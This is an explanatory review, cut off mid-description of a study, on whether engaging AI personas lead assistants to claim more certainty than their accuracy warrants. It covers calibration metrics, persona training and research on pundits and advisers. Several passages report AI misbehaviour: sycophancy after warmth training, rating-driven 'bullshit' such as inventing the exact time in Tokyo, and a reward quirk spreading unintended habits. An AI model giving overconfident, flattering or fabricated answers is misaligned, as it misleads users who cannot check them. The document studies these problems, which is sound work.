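# Do Engaging Personas Reward Overconfidence in AI Assistants?

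## What confidence, tone and persona mean here

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, which a company trains first to predict text and then to behave as a helpful assistant with a recognisable manner. Companies treat that manner as part of the product. OpenAI, for example, lets ChatGPT users choose a personality, from professional to quirky.

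Assistants also make mistakes, often without any sign of doubt. Many people think audiences prefer confident pundits to accurate ones, and users could have the same preference in assistants. A lively or warm persona might lead a model to claim more certainty than its accuracy warrants, and users, or training based on their preferences, might reward this. Testing this requires care with the word "confidence", which can mean the certainty an answer states, how confident its prose sounds, or the probability the model assigns to it.

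### One question, four answers

Many people get the capital of Australia wrong. An assistant could answer the question in any of these ways:

| | Hedged | Certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "I think it's Canberra." | "It's definitely Canberra." |
| **Lively** | "Ooh, great question, this one trips everybody up! I think it's Canberra!" | "Ooh, great question, this one trips everybody up! It's definitely Canberra!" |

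Expressed certainty, which is how sure a speaker claims to be in words or numbers, changes from left to right. Tone changes from top to bottom, and means the energy, warmth or assertiveness of an answer, apart from any level of certainty it states. Phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" and "I think", are called epistemic markers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) explains that linguists divide them into strengtheners and weakeners. "Ooh, great question" affects the tone of an answer but is neither a strengthener nor a weakener.

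If Sydney replaces Canberra in all four boxes, tone and expressed certainty stay the same, but every answer becomes wrong. In the October version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking leaves out tone, which the Spec covers under a separate principle that asks for "engaging and enjoyable" answers. Among the sample replies for that principle, both a dry explanation and a gushing one are marked down. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

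Researchers do not always keep the two columns and the two rows apart. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) defines external certainty as the confidence that a text conveys to an outside observer, including how assertive it appears. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise uses scoring instructions that cover how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments, and that mention "clear, decisive language". A rater following those instructions could easily score the lively "definitely" higher than the plain one, though both make the same claim with the same marker. The bare reply "Canberra" presents a different problem, because it contains no marker but most readers would still take it as certain.

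### Internal confidence

None of the four sentences shows how likely the model is to answer Canberra. Internal confidence is how likely an answer is according to the model's own probabilities or repeated samples, regardless of how certain the wording is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) distinguishes it from the confidence a model puts into words and the confidence a reader perceives.

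Researchers measure internal confidence in two ways. The first uses the probability a language model gives to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescale them to add up to one, and take the largest as the model's confidence. The second is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer comes up. If that answer is Canberra nine times in ten, internal confidence is 0.9, whether the model writes "I think" or "It's definitely" before it.

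In open-ended answers, token probabilities are a poorer guide to a model's confidence because, as Terranova and colleagues note, they reflect the fluency of the wording more than confidence in the claim. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in ten out of ten responses.

### Calibration, with numbers

Calibration is how closely expressed certainty matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, a model that states 70% confidence on a set of questions should get about 70% of them right (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*). *CALIBER* (2026) gives the formal condition that answers with stated confidence p should be correct with probability p.

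Overconfidence is expressed certainty higher than accuracy. Establishing it takes many answers, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant should be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Psychologists use the word more broadly, to cover both overestimation, in which people think they did better than they did, and overplacement, in which they exaggerate how well they did relative to others. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction. An assistant that states too high a probability that its own answers are correct is overestimating.

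Two formulas turn all this into a score. Let cᵢ be the confidence stated for answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let zᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared distance between them over N answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin k it takes the gap between accuracy and average stated confidence, and it weights that gap by the bin's share of all answers, nₖ/N:

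ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Zero is the best value for both.

Suppose two assistants each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first states 90% confidence in every answer, and the second states 70%. The first assistant's answers all fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so its calibration gap is 20 percentage points. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to its Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so its Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. The second assistant has no calibration gap. Each right answer adds 0.09 to its total and each wrong one adds 0.49, so its Brier score is 0.21.

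The difference between the scores, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap. If an assistant always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The (c − a)² term is the penalty for miscalibration. The a(1 − a) term, 0.21 for both assistants, remains even when c equals a. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove a lower bound of the same form for models whose stated confidence varies.

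An assistant can have a perfect ECE and still be fairly useless. As Wang and colleagues point out, an assistant that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has zero error, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Someone using the 70% assistant can't tell from its confidence which 30 answers to doubt. Another assistant might state 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. It also gets 70 right and has no calibration gap, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.15, because its confidence partly separates the good answers from the bad. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends the Brier score because it penalises poor sorting as well as miscalibration, whereas ECE captures only miscalibration.

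A more important limitation for claims about overconfidence is that ECE uses the absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy. An underconfident assistant that states 50% and is right 70% of the time therefore scores 20 points, the same as an overconfident one that states 90% and is right 70% of the time. To show that a persona makes a model overconfident, researchers need the direction of the gap as well as its size.

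Both formulas also need numbers, which assistants seldom give unprompted. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless asked and to prefer phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". Researchers then have to convert the phrases into numbers. Terranova and colleagues object to the usual practice of giving each hedge a single value, arguing that people interpret a hedge as a range and disagree about where the range lies. A small difference in calibration between two personas could therefore come from the conversion.

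### What the listener has to go on

Users don't have a hundred marked answers to compare assistants by. If they see one reply given at 90% confidence and another at 70%, and have nothing else to choose by, they may use the confidence heuristic, which means treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker is right. This is reasonable when speakers are calibrated. But with the two assistants above, it leads users to choose the overconfident one, which is no more accurate than the other.

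A track record, meaning how often a source has been right before as far as the listener can know, would help. To build one, the listener needs ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after acting on the advice. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia, writes down the wrong answer, Sydney, and never checks it gets no such feedback.

Reliance is acting on a source's answer, and it can differ from the trust people report in a questionnaire. A student may rate an assistant as untrustworthy and still copy its answer because they are short of time or have no better source.

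### How a model gets a persona

A persona is the character that a model presents because of its prompt or its training. The neutral default voice is also a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how a model trained only to predict text can play many characters, and later training teaches it a particular one, the helpful and honest "AI Assistant".

The quickest way to change the character is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, since retired, used a prompt that called for "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Xu and colleagues also used prompts to create their "expert" and "layman" personas.

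Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, builds the character into the model itself. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a full recipe:

1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements that describe the character. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with those statements in its system prompt, and the model in training answers the same prompts without them. Training then pushes the model towards the in-character answer in each pair and away from its own plain one.
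3. The model writes reflections on its new character and conversations with itself, and trains on 12,000 of these.

The pairwise step trains on preferences, treating the teacher's answers as the preferred ones. Developers also use human judgments. People compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers, and those scores guide the assistant's training.

A model can learn habits from a reward that its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward for the style of its Nerdy persona, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. The persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also spread to answers given without the persona. A reward for liveliness could in principle encourage sweeping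 claims in the same way.

An engaging persona is meant to make conversation pleasant or lively through warmth, enthusiasm, humour or strong character. An expert persona need not be engaging. Warmth and enthusiasm also differ from each other, and ChatGPT has had separate settings for them since December 2025 (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*).

Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing "manner over content". Asked where to buy steroids, their sarcastic, caring and poetic models all decline, each in its own voice. Certainty is hard to classify as either manner or content, since "will work" and "might work" differ by one word but make different claims. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT personality as a matter of style and tone, and most of the samples on its help page fit that description. All seven personalities answer yes when asked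 whether ants farm fungi, and the quirky one is suitably doubtful about teaching a raccoon to use a tennis racket ("You might get a raccoon to hold" one). The samples for the enthusiasm setting fit less well. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the enthusiastic advice on preparing for a job interview is that a few stories, questions and some research on the company "will do it", whereas in the calmer version preparation is "generally improved" by much the same steps. These samples are a company's illustrations of what its settings should do, so they show how easily certainty can change with tone, but not how often it does.

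### When a fall in accuracy is overconfidence

Suppose that training for warmth, which may or may not have this effect, cuts the 70% assistant's right answers from 70 in 100 to 60. If the assistant now states 60% confidence, it is less accurate but still calibrated, with no gap and a Brier score of 0.24. If it still states 70%, it is overconfident, with a gap of 10 points and a Brier score of 0.25. Accuracy is the same in both cases and the Brier scores are nearly the same, so a researcher could not tell which had happened from either figure alone. Overconfidence can also appear without new errors, if accuracy stays at 70% and stated confidence rises to 80%.

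The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant makes a sycophantic error if it names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally but Sydney when the user already believes it is Sydney. It may express less certainty in the wrong answer, as in "I suppose it could be Sydney", or as much as it would in the right one, as in "Yes, it's definitely Sydney!"

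## Three views of what an engaging persona does

Researchers hold three competing views on whether an engaging persona makes an assistant overconfident and, if so, why. On the reward view, people like confident answers, so products and training push engaging assistants towards overconfidence. On the separability view, a model can be warm or lively and still be accurate and well calibrated. On the feedback view, the effect depends on whether people can see an overconfident source's mistakes, because they stop trusting it once they do.

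The reward view and the separability view each combine arguments that different researchers made for different purposes, and no single author holds all of either view. Psychologists developed most of the feedback view in studies of human witnesses and advisers.

### Engagement rewards overconfidence

The reward view runs as follows:

1. People who can't check an answer prefer the source that sounds most certain.
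2. Engaging personas sound certain.
3. Companies compete for users and train models on people's ratings, so assistants come to resemble what people prefer.
4. An assistant built to be engaging will therefore claim more certainty than its accuracy warrants.

The claim about listeners comes from research on human advice. Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, which tested whether people prefer advisers who make extreme confidence judgments. An adviser who puts the chance of a share rising at 95% seems to know more than one who puts it at 65%. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) repeats a suggestion from earlier work that extreme forecasts may also appeal to people because they contrast the options more sharply.

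Competition can push advisers to cater to this preference. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, argue that advisers exaggerate their certainty more when they have to compete to sell their advice. Suppose one assistant says "I think it's Sydney" and another says "It's definitely Sydney". A user with no other information picks the second, which gives the company behind the first a reason to drop the hedge, even though doing so doesn't make its assistant more accurate.

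Training could have the same effect without any company intending it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that assertive wording skews raters' judgments and that training on those judgments may make models more assertive. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, develops a similar concern using Harry Frankfurt's philosophical distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings produces bullshit in this sense, even if a model has no intentions, because raters reward answers for seeming helpful and polished, and an answer can seem both without being true. Raters also mark down rudeness and refusals, so a model learns to stay courteous and cooperative even when it has no answer. In one of DeVilling's examples,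 a model gives the time in Tokyo to the minute without access to a clock.

Good calibration scores would not necessarily protect users. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right, but words every one as "The answer is X". Although its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, its users see 50 unqualified answers, 15 of them wrong, with no hint of which to check.

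These authors give the least support to the claim that engaging personas sound certain. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), which compares styles of AI advice for checking facts, comes closest to applying the whole argument to assistants. It predicts that an assistant optimised for user satisfaction will probably converge on "brief, direct, confident responses", a style that fits a curt expert better than a lively friend. If people reward certainty whatever the persona, training could produce overconfident assistants with no personality, and persona would have little to do with the problem.

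### Tone and certainty can be separated

Defenders of engaging personas can reply with this argument:

1. An answer's tone and the certainty it expresses are different properties, so a writer can change either one alone.
2. A model can learn to do the same from suitable training.
3. The harms that researchers have reported come from the way they trained their models, or from using warmth on every task.
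4. A warm or lively assistant can therefore be as accurate and well calibrated as a plain one.

A persona can make an answer livelier without making it more certain. "Ooh, great question, I think it's Canberra!" expresses no more confidence than "I think it's Canberra". *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to longer answers. The method starts with an answer in which each sentence already has a confidence level, and a first rewrite adds epistemic markers to match. A second rewrite adapts the tone, register and vocabulary to a target style, under instructions to keep "the exact confidence level" that each sentence conveys. The researchers presumably thought a model could follow that instruction, although it might still fail to.

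Evidence against this view comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), which reports that models became less accurate after training for warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth was the cause. It argues that a model trained on one kind of text, such as long everyday conversations, and tested on another, such as single factual questions, can lose accuracy whatever its tone. It adds that researchers need a second model, trained on the same conversations in their original tone, to isolate the effect of warmth.

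Shi and colleagues also object to using warmth everywhere, and find it more useful to ask when warmth suits the task. A student who has struggled for hours with a maths problem and feels stupid may need some kindness along with the correct solution, while someone who only wants the solution needs a direct answer.

This defence is narrower than the view it supports, because Shi and colleagues discuss warmth but not humour or enthusiasm, and defend warm models' accuracy and honesty but not their calibration. They also concede that tone still makes a difference. Ibrahim and colleagues do not firmly oppose separability. They leave open whether training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, could preserve both qualities.

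A more awkward problem is that the same words often convey both tone and certainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that hedges can also express politeness or commitment. A doctor who says "I think we should run another test" may have no doubt. If training for warmth adds polite hedges, users can't tell which hedges signal doubt, and the model may sound less certain than it should. This overlap is also a problem for the reward view, which depends on engaging personas sounding more certain.

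### Audiences correct overconfidence once they can see errors

The feedback view starts from the same trust in confident sources as the reward view, but explains it differently:

1. People trust confident sources because they assume that confidence is a sign of accuracy.
2. When they can compare a source's confidence with its record, they go by the comparison instead.
3. Users of AI assistants often can't compare the two, because they never learn which answers were wrong.
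4. Overconfidence therefore pays where feedback is missing, whatever the persona.

The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues developed the account in work on the credibility of witnesses. It starts from what they call the presumption of calibration: without evidence either way, listeners assume that a source is a good judge of how much it knows. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) proposes that an error leads listeners to reconsider this assumption. If a witness says "I'm certain the car was blue" and it was green, listeners have a reason to doubt the other things she is certain about, because she was also vouching for her memory. A witness who said "I think it was blue" made the same mistake but had indicated that she might be wrong. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman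 and Tenney, 2008) concludes that credibility rests on whether a source had good grounds for its beliefs, which neither confidence nor accuracy can establish alone.

Sah and colleagues compared this account with the confidence heuristic and proposed that which one applies depends on feedback. When feedback is clear and free, they expected calibration to matter more than confidence. When there is no feedback, they expected confidence to matter more. When feedback requires money or effort, they expected many people to forgo it and rely on confidence.

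In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI. They contend that users need timely ground-truth feedback and that in many domains they may not get it. For example, a person who asks an assistant whether to take a job never finds out how the other choice would have gone. They also list persona traits, namely agreeableness, projected confidence and imitated emotional connection, among the features that could build unearned trust.

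Tenney's later work suggests another way persona could matter. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) propose that confidence shown through posture or tone of voice has "plausible deniability". Speaking loudly in a meeting doesn't commit someone to being 70% or 95% sure, so when she turns out to be wrong, her colleagues can't point to a false claim she made about herself. They make an exception for gestures tied to a definite claim, such as an enthusiastic nod in reply to a pointed question.

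The hypothesis concerns people's voices and bodies, but it may carry over to text. A user with an atlas can disprove an assistant's "It's definitely Sydney", but can't disprove a lively phrase like "Ooh, great question!" If users read liveliness as a sign of competence, they might keep doing so after seeing errors, and feedback alone would not solve the problem.

### Where the views part

The views lead to different remedies. DeVilling would train raters to penalise unjustified assertions, so that a model is rewarded less for sounding certain without justification. Someone who accepts the separability view would keep the persona and change the training examples, or limit warmth to the tasks that suit it. Someone who accepts the feedback view would give priority to helping users find out which answers were wrong.

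Three disputed points separate them:

| Disputed point | Would favour the reward view | Would favour a rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Does persona change expressed certainty at equal accuracy? | An engaging persona claims more certainty than a plain one on questions that both answer equally well. | The two claim the same certainty, which favours the separability view. |
| Do raters reward that certainty? | Raters prefer the more certain of two matching answers even when both are wrong. | Raters prefer certainty only in right answers and like engaging answers for other reasons, which favours the separability view. |
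| Do users discount certainty after errors? | Users go on relying on a confident assistant after learning that it was wrong. | Users rely on it less after seeing errors but not otherwise, which favours the feedback view. |

Testing the effect of persona requires comparing personas at equal accuracy, because extra errors alone can make a model overconfident. Those errors would count against the separability view, but they wouldn't show that engaging personas sound more certain. Xu and colleagues compared stated confidence and accuracy across their expert and layman personas, and the same design would work for an enthusiast or a warm friend. The reward view describes a tendency, so supporting it takes evidence from a range of models and personas. One lively model that is accurate and well calibrated would prove that separation is possible, though not that ordinary training achieves it.

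Evidence that raters like confident answers would not settle the second dispute, because confidence is good when the answer is right. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank answers to questions within its abilities in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec, from confident and right down to confident and wrong. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a rater who prefers a plain "Canberra" to a hedged one is following that order, while a rater who prefers a plain "Sydney" to a hedged one is rewarding overconfidence.

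Raters might also dislike doubt without especially liking certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes their bias as one against expressions of uncertainty, and training on such a bias could produce bare answers rather than answers full of "definitely". *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human ratings encourage, scores confident statements and admissions of uncertainty as separate traits. To test the effect of persona, researchers would have to vary tone and certainty independently. Otherwise, raters who preferred a lively "definitely" to a plain "I think" could be responding to either the liveliness or the certainty.

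To settle the dispute over errors, researchers need experiments in which at least some users learn the right answers. Without that information, as Sah and colleagues note, the confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration both predict that people will follow the more confident source. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) shows people confidence indicators with a chatbot's answers and measures their trust before and after revealing which answers were correct. But it uses labels rather than personas, so testing the plausible deniability hypothesis also requires comparing an assistant that states its certainty with one that only sounds lively. Researchers should measure reliance as well as trust, since the two can differ.

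Sah and colleagues also ask whether an adviser's confidence affects how much people want to see the adviser's record. If users are less inclined to check a confident answer, the reward and feedback views could both be right, because overconfidence would help keep users from discovering errors, and discovering them might correct it.

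## Whether audiences reward confident pundits more than accurate ones

The reward view starts from the claim that people who can't check an answer prefer the source that sounds most certain. Much of the evidence comes from studies of human forecasters, including media pundits. To show that audiences prefer confidence to accuracy, researchers need to know how certain the forecasters sounded, how often they were right and how popular they were. Each of the best-known studies of pundits lacks adequate data on at least one of these.

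### Balanced experts and media attention

*Expert Political Judgment*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005), reported on almost 20 years of forecasts by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. The experts answered in private and were promised anonymity. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. In one example from Collins's notes on the book, the outcomes were that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (Metaxas and Leigh, 2013) puts the total at 27,450 judgments. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues) puts it at 82,361, about three times as many, presumably because it counts each rating separately.

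Tetlock gave the experts one score for calibration and another for discrimination, which measured whether they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. He compared both scores with those of an imaginary chimp that gives every outcome the same chance. The chimp can be well calibrated without being very useful, like the assistant that states 70% for every answer. The experts were better than the chimp at discrimination but worse at calibration, and their combined score was only slightly better.

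The experts' main problem was overconfidence. Events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock told the radio show Knowledge at Wharton. Some groups did far worse. In a newspaper article about the project, Tetlock reported that "boomsters" gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

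The best forecasters stood out more for how they thought than for what they believed. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and concede exceptions, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything through one big idea. He also found that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the measures have in common, about 14% and 8%, so many balanced experts must still have been overconfident, famous, or both.

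Tetlock cautions that cause surely runs in both directions. Overconfident experts may attract reporters because they are more quotable, but they may also be more eager to seek attention. Audiences affected the result only indirectly, because producers and editors choose who appears. Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between a pundit who predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. The first is more certain but also has a much more exciting story. A pundit who was just as certain that nothing would happen there might not get on air either.

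Tone is another possible explanation. Tetlock describes hedgehogs as having "an infectious confidence and enthusiasm", so producers could be choosing them for either quality. He also measured overconfidence from private ratings, which don't measure how certain the experts sounded in public.

Sources disagree on whether famous experts were worse forecasters. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias blog post summarising the book's tables, reports a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy. Metaxas and Leigh, however, write that Tetlock found no evidence that more famous experts differed in accuracy, with fame measured by Google hits. Either way, the media didn't favour accurate forecasters. Tetlock attributes this only partly to viewers' tastes. He argues that even people who value accuracy have little way of knowing that they give it up when they switch from a fox to a hedgehog.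 His argument fits the feedback view at least as well as the reward view.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Viewers of two Australian political programmes had few predictions by which to judge pundits' accuracy. Metaxas and Leigh searched transcripts of the Sunday programmes *Insiders* and *Meet the Press* from the months before the 2007 and 2010 federal elections. In 32 hours of television they found 20 falsifiable predictions (ones that events could prove wrong), or one every 96 minutes. Those on *Insiders* lasted about three seconds on average.

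They judged 13 of the 20 correct, but six of the predictions concerned only the timing of the election. The pundits on *Insiders*, mostly journalists, got 12 out of 15 right. Those on *Meet the Press* got one out of five. Party strategists made four of those five predictions, each in favour of their own side.

Otherwise the pundits hedged, with phrases like "could be", "my guess" and "who knows?". Paul Kelly, who appeared most often in the sample, thought Prime Minister John Howard would survive a threat to his leadership, but added that "you can't rule out the possibility that something might happen". Another pundit advised viewers to "watch Canning", a seat held by the Liberal Party. The Labor candidate there gained votes but lost, and Metaxas and Leigh could not say whether the pundit had been right.

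Hedges like these protect the speaker but don't tell the listener much. If a pundit gave percentages, such as a 70% chance for Labor, viewers could check them over many forecasts, which they can't do with "who knows?". Kelly and others appeared regularly without making many firm claims, which complicates the popular picture of pundits as confident. But the study has no audience figures, so it can't show whether viewers would have liked bolder pundits more.

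### Followers on Twitter

Sports pundits make predictions that are easier to check, because a game has a winner and a date. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) used this to compare how much confidence and accuracy help people who want an audience. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, they collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city, more than a billion in all. They then searched for phrases that predicted a winner. The search could pick up "the Bears will totally destroy the Dogs" while excluding "the Bears will not destroy the Dogs". This left 1.6 million predictions.

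They scored confidence by the strength of the verb, using an existing ranking that puts "shock" above "startle" and "startle" above "surprise". A tweet saying the Bears would "destroy" the Dogs counted as confident, but one saying they would "beat" them did not. They classified accounts that claimed sports expertise as professional if Twitter had verified them and amateur if not.

Smith and Wooten then used a regression to estimate how follower counts changed with accuracy and confidence, holding constant other factors including the account's age, its engagement with other users and how often it tweeted. Among professionals, perfect accuracy was associated with about 3.5% more followers and consistent confidence with almost 17% more. Among amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%.

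Networks and newspapers select professional pundits but not amateurs, so if confidence had helped only the professionals, the explanation could have been that television promotes confident people. Because the results were similar for both groups, Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the public.

However, the verbs may not measure certainty. "The Bears will beat the Dogs" and "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" both state without a hedge that the Bears will win. The second predicts a bigger win, in livelier language. Smith and Wooten acknowledge that by "confident" they mean only "sounding confident", and they compare popular pundits to a roulette player who draws a crowd by being "more animated". So the study may be more about tone than certainty, and tone is also the difference between the plain and lively answers about Canberra. If so, the study is evidence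 that liveliness attracts an audience, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence does.

The small reward for accuracy is also hard to interpret. ESPN's account made 27 predictions and got 41% right, and the broadcaster Mike Greenberg's made 13 and got 15% right. With 27 predictions, luck alone typically shifts the percentage by nine or ten points, so a pundit's record in one set of play-offs is a poor guide to skill. This random error makes accuracy look less important than it is. How strongly a pundit writes probably varies less, so the comparison likely favours confidence.

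The regression also cannot show that bold verbs attracted the followers. Account owners gain followers over years and may learn to write more boldly as their audiences grow. People also follow sports accounts for jokes, news and company. A fan can enjoy reading that the Bears will destroy the Dogs without believing it or betting on it, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a medicine wants a correct answer.

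*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) deals better with luck, using a statistical model designed to separate it from skill. It analyses 72 million posts by more than 29,000 financial influencers on StockTwits, a social network for investors. It estimates that 28% gave valuable advice, while 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that people who followed their tips would have lost money relative to the risk they took. The skilled influencers had fewer followers than the rest, posted less and usually took a more neutral stance, whereas the less skilled were persistently too optimistic. Audiences can therefore fail to reward accuracy even when researchers measure it well, but neither optimism about a share nor frequent posting is the same as certainty.

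### Choosing between advisers

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which Price and Stone held accuracy constant and varied only stated confidence. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's press release on the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser.

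In the second and third experiments, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third, it also affected how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made. This could be a problem for the feedback view, because advisers' track records are less of a corrective if people misjudge those records in favour of the most confident adviser.

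How much the preference would cost an investor depends on how they use the advice. An investor who put the same amount into every stock that an adviser thought likely to rise would have picked about as many winners with either adviser, but an investor who put more into the stocks given the highest probabilities would have risked too much by following the overconfident adviser.

Price and Stone's advisers were fictional and couldn't respond to what customers wanted. Radzevick and Moore used real advisers in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. According to a press account, *do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011), volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

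The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when guessers could only choose whether to buy from a single adviser. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident even then, and that their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made this existing tendency worse, and on the reward view it should do the same among companies that sell assistants.

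But the experiment gave confidence an unusually large role. In the first round, buyers could judge advisers only by their confidence, and in later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong. People comparing two assistants can read the answers themselves, along with any reasons or sources, before choosing one.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser can say confidently that an outcome is uncertain, as in "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win." In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) suspected that earlier research had confused a dislike of hesitant advisers with a dislike of uncertain advice, so they ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to separate the two.

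In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of basketball or baseball games on the day of play and earned more for correct predictions. Each received advice based on betting markets, so it was always good. The researchers varied whether the adviser began with "I am not sure, but" and, separately, whether the advice itself was certain. Participants then rated the advice and the adviser. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and a blog post that quotes the results at length, Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), between them cover these wordings:

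| Wording | Ratings, compared with a plain "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Cubs will win" | Worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am X% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better |
| "I am very confident that the Cubs will win" | Better |

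Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own predictions. In the last two studies, they chose between two advisers. When the first made a certain prediction and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisers swapped roles, 16.2% did. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from expressing themselves confidently, "but not from communicating false certainty".

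This seems to contradict Price and Stone, but the two studies made different comparisons. Price and Stone's students chose between a moderate probability and a more extreme one. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a flat prediction, and a flat prediction may seem naive to anyone who knows how often favourites lose. In their seventh study, run in a laboratory, uncertain advice did better against certain advice when the stated probability was larger. People may therefore like advisers who give odds and still prefer one who says 90% to one who says 60%. In that case, an adviser whose honest figure is 60% would have a reason to exaggerate, although Gaertig and Simmons argue that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident.

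The follow-up measured what people did with the advice rather than how they rated it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies, most of them again about sport, with 17,615 participants. Participants made a prediction and then saw another from an adviser, which in ten of the studies was a statistical model. In most of the studies, they chose which of the two to submit for a possible bonus. Half of the advice was a single best guess, such as 45 points, and the other half added a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points.

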